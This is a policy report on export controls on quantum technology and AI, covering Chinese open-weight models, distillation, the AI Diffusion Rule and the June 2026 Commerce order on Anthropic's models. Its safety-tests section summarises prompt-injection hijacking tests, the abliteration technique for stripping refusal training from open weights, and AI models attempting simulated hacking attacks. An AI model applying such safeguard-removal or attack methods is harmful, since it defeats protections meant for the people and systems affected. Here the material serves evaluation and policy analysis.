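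### Exemptions for allies

BIS requires a license to send these items to any country, even Canada, but waives it for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The waiver applies item by item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not refrigerators qualifies only for the computers.

Suppose an American company has orders for an export-controlled refrigerator from four cities. It can ship to London without a license because Britain has matching controls. Under the original list of exempt countries, it would need a license to ship to Seoul but could expect to get one, since BIS presumes approval for close partners. BIS would judge an application for São Paulo case by case and presume denial for Shanghai.

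South Korea's treatment in September 2024 was awkward because two months earlier the United States had launched the Quantum Development Group to coordinate research, supply chains and standards among 13 countries, including South Korea. The Korea Times' *US highlights quantum technology cooperation with S. Korea, other partners* (2026) reports that South Korea hosted the group's sixth meeting in October 2026. Exemption from licensing depends on a country's own export rules, not on membership in the group.

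Britain, Canada, Japan and several European countries had introduced similar controls in the months before the American rule. European Union members at first acted separately because the EU normally copies its list from the Wassenaar list, and Russia's veto had kept quantum computers off it. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the member states confirmed on May 23, 2025 that they had accepted shared commitments outside Wassenaar, which allowed the European Commission to add quantum computers to the common EU list. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* dates the change to November 15, 2025. At least 31 countries now control exports of quantum computers, counting all 27 EU members, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

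Export controls between friendly countries matter because few quantum companies can buy everything they need at home. Goldstuck's *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle* reports that industry associations surveyed 160 companies in 15 countries and found that 90% use foreign suppliers and 74% sell abroad. Even companies with fewer than ten employees reported suppliers and customers in several countries.

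The European industry association QuIC wants faster licensing and permission for companies to export to South Korea under an existing EU general authorization. Its complaint about slow licensing is plausible, especially for small companies. But Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, points out that the association gives no data on how long licenses take, so QuIC's paper doesn't show whether a typical delay is two weeks or six months.

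President Trump's Executive Order 14413, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (June 2026), directs the State and Commerce Departments to harmonize export controls with allies and help American quantum companies sell to friendly countries. Their report is due by December 19, 2026. The order itself changes no threshold, but the law firm Jenner & Block expects tighter restrictions on specialized parts (*Two New Executive Orders on Quantum Computing*).

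### Why Chinese researchers can keep working

Under the usual deemed-export rules, American companies would need a license for each Chinese employee who works with controlled quantum technology. BIS concluded that this would be "devastating" to progress in the field, citing a worldwide shortage of quantum specialists and the large number of foreigners whom American universities train. More than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents. According to *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024), Carl Williams, a consultant formerly at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that about half the technical workforce is foreign and that Chinese citizens are the largest group.

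BIS therefore issued a general license, which employers can use without applying for it. It covers citizens and permanent residents of China, Russia, Iran and other countries that BIS treats as security concerns. Researchers from most other countries do not need it, because BIS left them out of the quantum deemed-export requirement.

If a start-up in Colorado hires a Chinese engineer who has just finished a doctorate, it can show her controlled designs on her first day. By the following February 1, the company must send BIS a report that describes the technology and what it is for, and includes the personal details a license application would contain. If she leaves, the company has 30 days to tell BIS and must also say, if it knows, whether she is moving to another American employer or to a job in a country of concern.

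If a report suggests a security problem, BIS can end this permission for an individual engineer by requiring a license before the engineer sees anything more. The general license also excludes anyone on the Entity List or the government's other trade blacklists, and doesn't cover prohibited uses such as weapons development. People already employed on September 6, 2024, have a separate exemption, so the general license matters mainly for those who joined later.

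Zhang writes that the exemption does not apply to employees of companies headquartered in China. In the rule, that restriction is part of a similar license for advanced chip technology, not the quantum license, although a Chinese employer on the Entity List would still be ineligible under the quantum license.

Universities also have to file reports, but only for controlled technology. The fundamental research exclusion covers work that a laboratory intends to publish. For example, a professor might have to report a Chinese student who uses a supplier's confidential amplifier designs, but not one who works only on research meant for publication.

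The same rule was stricter about 3D printers for metal parts. BIS had no comparable information about foreign workers in that industry, so it required licenses for newly hired Chinese and Russian engineers. BIS had security concerns about both technologies, so the quantum industry's dependence on foreign staff evidently persuaded officials to be more lenient there.

Reporting is cheaper than licensing, but it still costs money. Williams said that large companies already have export lawyers, while a start-up would have to keep paying for outside advice. A small company choosing between two equally good candidates might prefer the one who requires no reporting.

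Kate Timmerman, chief executive of the Chicago Quantum Exchange, was more positive, saying BIS had designed the controls not to inhibit research in the United States or collaboration with foreign scientists. Her description fits allied countries better than China. The general license lets a Chinese physicist see controlled designs in Chicago, but a colleague there would need an export license to email the same files to Hefei. The rule makes it easier for Chinese researchers to join American laboratories than to work with them from China.

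BIS asked for comments on whether to remove the general license, and the former BIS official Kevin Wolf expected a decision about a year later. The license was still in force in June 2026, according to the National Law Review. Executive Order 14413 does not change the license but includes a plan to expand an FBI team that protects quantum research from foreign intelligence services. The order also encourages the movement of "people and ideas" among like-minded countries, which do not include China.

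Nobody has published a good measurement of how the rule affected hiring. BIS is in the best position to make one, because employers have sent it reports since November 2024. It could start by counting new Chinese employees each year. It would have to separate the effect of the reporting requirement from that of visa policy, which BIS says was already making quantum specialists unsure whether they could work in the United States.

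### Chinese suppliers after the controls

Before 2024, US export controls on quantum technology mostly targeted particular Chinese buyers. The Quantum Insider's *Qubits For Peace* (2025) traces the tightening to 2021, when the United States banned exports to eight Chinese quantum companies. In May 2024, BIS added 22 Chinese organizations, including the University of Science and Technology of China, to the Entity List over quantum technology.

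MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, links the listings to a 72-qubit superconducting computer built by Origin Quantum. BIS accused the listed organizations of supporting China's military. Origin Quantum had used German equipment, and American controls alone might not have kept the company from getting it.

The September 2024 performance limits would not have covered Origin Quantum's machine either. To be covered, the 72-qubit machine would have needed an error rate of 0.01% or less, far better than any superconducting computer achieved at the time. The Entity List restricts organizations like Origin Quantum much more broadly, since it covers even a refrigerator too weak to fall under the 2024 rule.

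Elias Huber argues in RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) that the controls only temporarily disrupted China's access to hardware and its training of specialists. Chinese laboratories had preferred established foreign suppliers to untested local ones. Once they could no longer count on imports, they began working with Chinese companies to improve their products. Local suppliers can also repair equipment on site, while a foreign machine might have to go back to Europe or the United States.

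Some of this would have happened without the 2024 rule. The Chinese government had funded domestic suppliers for years, and Washington had signaled in 2018 that it might control quantum technology, which gave Chinese companies six years to prepare. Huber describes a convincing mechanism but gives no production figures from before and after the controls, so his evidence does not show how much they sped up domestic production.

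Chinese companies were making dilution refrigerators within a year of the rule. A photograph published with Huber's article shows technicians assembling one at Hefei Zhileng Cryogenic Technology in April 2025. The photograph does not show how many the company makes or whether its machines match foreign ones in cooling power and reliability.

Replacing foreign refrigerators is still easier for China than replacing foreign memory for AI chips. Huawei needs millions of memory stacks a year, and a factory that makes them poorly will waste most of its output. A quantum laboratory may need only a few refrigerators, which skilled technicians can build one at a time. Huber also argues that the quantum supply chain is shallower and less specialized than the semiconductor supply chain.

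China is also becoming an exporter of quantum equipment. The Chinese company Precilaser has sold Harvard University nearly 100 sets of laser equipment for quantum experiments. Lasers matter most for computers based on atoms, trapped ions or light. Soderling explains in *Dual-Use Supply Chains and the New Geopolitics of Control* that photonic and atom-based machines shift demand toward optical controls and chipmaking tools. If one of these designs overtakes superconducting computers, the limit on refrigerators will matter less and China will start from a stronger position.

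Huber wants Britain to keep buying some Chinese quantum parts, partly to learn from Chinese advances. He thinks Western countries are unlikely to stay ahead in every area. His advice makes sense for lasers in university laboratories, where the direct security risk is small, but less sense for military equipment, since a supplier could cut off spare parts in a crisis.

### Would the controls protect secret messages?

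Codebreaking is one of the main reasons for controlling quantum computers, but today's machines are far too small for it. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take just under a million qubits with an error rate of 0.1%, down from his 2019 estimate of 20 million. Newer designs may reduce the number again, but the BIS limits start far lower, at 34 qubits.

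The low starting point makes more sense as an attempt to slow down the engineering. BIS bases its limits on the machines' technical sophistication and does not claim that a 34-qubit computer could break codes. A Chinese team that studied an imported machine, or used it for experiments, might solve control and error-correction problems sooner and reach a million qubits earlier.

An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. Suppose Chinese intelligence records a message in 2027 that must stay secret until 2037. If China has such a computer in 2035, it can read the message two years too early. An export control that delays the computer to 2037 would protect this message, but not a message that must stay secret until 2050.

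Post-quantum encryption would protect both. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. In *The Quantum Revolution*, Freymann, Orbell and colleagues (2026) call it the practical defense against recorded messages. They are less impressed by quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as quantum signals, because it is expensive and works only over limited distances.

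Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 requires the most important US federal systems to use post-quantum methods for establishing encryption keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026). Protecting keys is more urgent because an adversary can record traffic today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, while forged signatures are mainly a danger once that computer exists.

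New encryption cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and many private companies will switch to it later than the government. A delay in China's quantum program would give those messages and companies some protection. That benefit shrinks as more of the world switches, while the controls continue to burden researchers and suppliers.

In December 2026, AI also emerged as a codebreaking threat. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They reported no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer US post-quantum standards, which both plan to adopt by mid-2027.

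Limits on qubits and refrigerators do not stop an attack that AI discovers. They still matter for encryption that only a quantum computer is known to threaten. That may still include RSA-2048, which the new findings do not break, according to the Financial Times. As far as outsiders can judge from the two companies' statement, post-quantum encryption protects against both AI-discovered attacks and quantum computers. Codebreaking is therefore a better argument for replacing vulnerable encryption quickly than for restricting quantum computers indefinitely.

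There is no such simple defense against the other military uses, in materials and sensing. Sensors are much closer to use than codebreaking computers. Executive Order 14413 requires the Pentagon to choose at least three sensor projects that it can put into service by September 30, 2028. But the 2024 rule is poorly suited to this concern, because many sensors that measure gravity or magnetic fields use clouds of atoms and ordinary lasers, and do not need the ultra-cold refrigerators that BIS restricted.

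## Chinese open-weight models built under chip limits

Chinese companies have kept fairly close to the best American AI models despite four years of chip controls. By most estimates, they were four to eight months behind in mid-2026, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. The gap has probably grown since then. Chinese companies learn from published research and train on the answers of American models. They also release many models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. The chip shortage hurts them more when they need to run many experiments or serve millions of users.

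### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek trained them on H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to stay within the October 2022 limits. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

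Investors were reacting partly to a reported training cost of less than $6 million. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) explains that V3's main training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. A cluster of 2,048 H800s would need about 57 days to supply those chip-hours and would cost about $61 million to buy, assuming $30,000 per chip. The reported figure is not what DeepSeek actually paid, and it leaves out other research costs, including salaries, failed experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

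DeepSeek did reduce the computing resources it needed. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation of a conventional model the same size. DeepSeek also used low-precision arithmetic and reduced memory use and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's perhaps ten times as many, though the o1 figure is little more than a guess.

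Jensen Huang and many others concluded that the export controls had failed, because a company limited to weakened chips had caught up with a leading American developer. Scarcity may have helped by giving DeepSeek a strong reason to look for ways to use less computing power. Supporters of the controls replied that the H800 was nearly as good as the restricted H100. They also pointed out that American companies could apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips. V3 and R1 are good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but they don't show what tighter limits would have done.

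### How far behind Chinese models are

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, entered the Artificial Analysis model ranking in third place. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best Chinese model in late November, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Alibaba's latest large model, Qwen 4, is closed and available only through an online service.

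Several testers have expressed such differences in months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, has evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro and, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Clark (2026) quotes results from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *Import AI 465*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Epoch AI tracks overall ability, and Barry applies Epoch AI's methods to hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

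| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), overall ability | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models, by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 |
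| UK AISI, via Clark | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, hacking skills | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking skills | 6–7 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show a difference. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The unpublished test probably measures the gap better, because developers cannot train for questions they have never seen.

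Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%. Converting this difference in scores into a lead in months requires knowing how quickly scores on the same test were rising.

The estimated gap between American and Chinese models also depends on how the months are counted. Suppose the best American model scored 100 on January 1, a new American model scored 120 on April 1, and a Chinese model scored 110 on July 1. The gap is six months counting from the first American model and three counting from the second. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's scores, which here gives a gap of four and a half months.

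A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months ahead can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long.

Most of these measurements predate the releases of autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months if American companies can keep their models' answers from Chinese developers. Kimi's fall in the ranking also suggests a widening gap, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests between July and November, so the two positions are not strictly comparable.

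### Published methods and open weights

Once a company shows that something is possible, others can often work out how to do it. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with much less computing power. Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release.

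Copying also helps American companies, which can read DeepSeek's papers and use its efficiency methods. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leading developers continued to improve theirs. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

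Open weights let developers skip the original training. A university or company can download a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese open-weight releases with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, with the largest gains among small models.

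US export controls do little to stop this kind of spread. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered only closed weights, and it never took effect. (China has proposed its own limits on exporting models, which could reduce the supply of new ones.)

Many American developers already use Chinese models. Mozilla counted the tokens that developers processed in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese open-weight models. A joint investigation by two House committees also found wide use across the American economy, much of it hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The models have not brought in much money, however. Closed models earned 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation.

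### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. If the answers include reasoning steps, the developer's model can learn those as well.

DeepSeek tested this openly by training Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 97.3% and 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still reached 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. Distillation can therefore transfer a narrow skill with little compute, while broad scientific knowledge seems to need a larger model.

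American companies say Chinese developers distill their models without permission. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Three US security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

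There is no agreement on how much distillation helps. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but the actual gap is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips would. These figures are consistent with each other if China has a sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power and each doubling brings roughly the same improvement. But the estimate is probably too high, because it would mean that distillation explains the entire difference between 13 months and six and a half, and that DeepSeek's own inventions and copied methods contributed nothing.

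Epoch AI more cautiously guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs by several times, but less than tenfold. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the effect is oversold, and that outputs from a stronger model give a useful start on reasoning but are not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* makes the same case, noting that GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about 750 billion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion. A developer also has to train a reasoning model by trial and error on its own problems, which imitation cannot fully replace.

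Events in 2027 may help settle the argument, because American companies have strengthened their defenses against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that distillation matters mostly for post-training, which refines an existing model. Pretraining, which builds a new model's basic abilities, depends much more on computing power. If Chinese developers had relied heavily on distillation, their existing models should now improve more slowly. A chip shortage would mainly delay their new flagships.

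The early evidence is mixed. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an update to an existing model, in November 2026. Its new flagship, GLM-5.5, was planned for the same month but was not released, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better defenses against distillation were part of the reason.

### Why experiments and users need so many chips

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If no other country had any, the United States would have 94% of the world total and China 6%. If other countries had 15%, a figure assumed for illustration, the shares would be 80% and 5%. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's at the end of 2025, which implies that China had about 9% of the world total. The United States added chips faster in 2026, which may explain part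 of the difference, and the two organizations may count rented chips differently.

DeepSeek showed that a developer can train one strong model with a small part of this computing power. But before the final training run, researchers have to find out which ideas work and whether they still work in larger models. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on such experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on them than on final training runs, even though they can copy some of what American companies discover. Anthropic's computing budget in 2025 was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

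A company with few chips has to test fewer ideas or test them one after another. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, adds that the shortage makes it harder for Chinese companies to attract researchers from the United States, who would have less freedom to try out ideas. She doubts that China's plentiful electricity can make up for the shortage, because cheap power helps a company run inefficient chips only if it has enough of them.

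Serving users can also take more computation than training. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 74 billion operations for R1. If 100 million people each used 5,000 tokens a day, the service would need 3.7 × 10²² operations daily and would match the computation used in R1's entire training after 108 days. With a billion users, it would take about 11 days.

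Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it because large models need a lot of memory even for a single user. Its weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need two such servers just to load the model.

The chip shortage may soon slow the release of new models too. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 could then slip to around the middle of 2027. Reuters' source expects the November rule on rented chips to delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and existing rentals can continue until at least February.

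Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

### Did the controls push China toward open models?

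Export controls might have made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, because a downloaded model keeps working even if US-China relations worsen and American companies cut off access to their closed models. Jin and colleagues looked for evidence of this on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. They counted forks, copies of a project that users make in their own accounts, in the weeks around four American policy decisions: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

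The study compares each week with the week before the decision. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers the study classifies as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those it classifies as American. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. The researchers also ran a version that subtracts the same comparison for other kinds of software, to remove changes that affected all programmers. They present the overall pattern only as an association.

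The study's method for identifying Chinese developers has a serious weakness. It counts every fork before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub timestamps are in Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American East Coast. If a new project became popular in Europe, the study would record that popularity as Chinese interest.

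The timing of the controls creates further problems. The week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese programmers would have become more active afterward even without a new policy. Subtracting activity on other software should correct for this, but the 0.131 figure omits that step. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release alone could have increased forks. The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice, since it mainly subsidized American chip factories.

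Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research on saving computing power grew relative to American research after the 2022 controls. They counted papers on subjects such as compressing models and running them on phones. They compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's output, so general growth in Chinese AI research would produce some of the same increase.

Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the US and China mention Chinese open models at similar rates, but American patents almost never mention them. They suspect that American companies use Chinese models and avoid naming them for legal reasons. Publication delays may also explain part of the gap, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, and many Chinese models became popular only in 2025.

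A better study would identify developers' countries from their profiles and compare projects that depend on restricted chips with similar ones that do not. Until someone does this, the safer conclusion is that Chinese open models spread quickly while the controls were tightening. DeepSeek's success also gave other companies a reason to publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it switched to open ones.

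### Safety tests

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

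The comparison of safeguards favors American models in one respect. CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, with extra filters that block dangerous requests, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may add to its own service. The results are therefore a fair guide to what someone can do with a private copy of GLM-5.2, but not to what customers who use Z.ai's own service experience.

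Anyone with a private copy of an open-weight model, Chinese or American, can go further and remove its training to refuse. In one method, abliteration, a user finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, so its results understate how easily people could misuse open-weight models.

Removable safeguards matter more as models become more capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack.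 In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so readers might suspect CAISI of judging Chinese models too harshly. But its reports include favorable results, and British testers shared the findings on Kimi K3.

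Chinese companies publish few safety results for their own models. SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies from 2021 to September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to the news site Arab48, which cites Reuters. Only nine of the 31 had results available by the time of release. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, says it evaluates its models and has testers attack them.

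### What open weights give safety researchers

A researcher outside an AI company can usually study a closed model only by sending it questions and reading the answers. With open weights, the researcher can also examine the model's internal activity, change the weights to find out what causes a behavior, or train in a flaw and check whether a safety test detects it. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same model years later, even if the developer has withdrawn it.

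CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and checked some of Z.ai's reported scores without sending the company anything. By contrast, to measure the full abilities of the American models, CAISI used versions that the public cannot get, with the extra filters turned off.

These benefits must be weighed against the help open weights give attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between publishing and withholding weights in terms of how soon different groups would obtain a similar model if the developer kept its own closed. Well-funded attackers might steal one, distill one or use a foreign release. In the baseline example, they take about 1.05 years on average, while defenders such as small software projects take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights would raise both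 shares to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

Attackers with few resources gain the most from the release of such a model because they have almost no other way to get one, and nobody can recall the weights afterward. Commey compares four release policies, from keeping a model closed to publishing it with minimal restrictions, and finds that each comes out best under some assumptions. Because he chose the acquisition times for illustration, his analysis can help identify what to measure but can't establish whether a particular release is safe.

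The usefulness of Chinese open models for safety research also depends on who can run them. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scores 40 on a capability index and the best that fits on one server scores 52.6, compared with about 63 for the strongest. A university laboratory with one server therefore studies models well below the frontier and might miss dangerous behavior that appears only in stronger systems.

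Developers also tend to publish weights without the material used to produce them. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with enough information about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. A researcher who finds a harmful behavior in such a model can often locate it in the weights but cannot trace it to the data that produced it. Outside researchers cannot examine Qwen 4's weights either.

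## Controls on AI models themselves

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that people can copy, publish or use over the internet from another country. The United States and China have both tried to apply export controls to models. The United States issued a rule on the weights of closed models in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, and the company withdrew them worldwide for 19 days. In October 2026 China proposed licensing exports of its largest models, but the proposal would still let foreigners use them online and would probably still let developers publish them.

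### The American rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would take a little over three months to perform that many. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4% as many operations.

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists several exceptions to the rule. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights to most places, though not to countries under a US arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one. If BIS had judged power by test results, a closed American model would have become exempt as soon as anyone published a better open model. Chinese open models were four to eight months behind in mid-2026, so the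 control on each American model might have lasted less than a year. This limit was sensible because a license requirement achieves little once people can download a better model.

The rule also addressed a gap in chip controls. A Chinese company's California subsidiary could rent servers in Oregon, train a model there and send the weights to Beijing without exporting any chips. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, BIS added a foreign direct product rule for weights and guidance to help American cloud companies spot such customers.

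China's Commerce Ministry objected at once to the controls on chips and "model parameters", calling them a misuse of national security, as Shine's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* reports. BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it, so nobody can say how well its control on model weights would have worked. Holland & Knight confirm that the November 2026 rule on rented computing removed that control and the foreign direct product rule that went with it.

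### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model. Officials had learned of a reported way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use for hacking.

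The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports and takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers. BIS also used one to block exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. The order to Anthropic was far broader because it covered all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

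Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is a weak basis for a worldwide ban, since a programmer in Toronto, for example, poses no obvious risk of that kind.

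The first ground is broader, but the law sets a process for using it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to ask whether Commerce had carried out the required interagency consultation and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

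No court has settled the question. SC Media UK reports that Legion, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on June 23 because its developers in Canada had lost access. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

### Why Anthropic shut off everyone

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for Americans too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A member of Britain's House of Lords said the notice was less than 90 minutes, according to Hansard's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

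An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. Screening users by address would mistakenly block an American on holiday in Lisbon and admit a Brazilian engineer working in Texas. Many customers are companies that share one account among their staff or build the model into products for their own users, whom Anthropic may never deal with directly.

Even with a good identity check, the company would have risked violating the order. If a service has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and its check misclassifies one foreigner in a thousand as American, it gives 50,000 people access without a license. Shutting down was the only quick way to be sure of obeying the order.

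### Foreign staff, testers and allies

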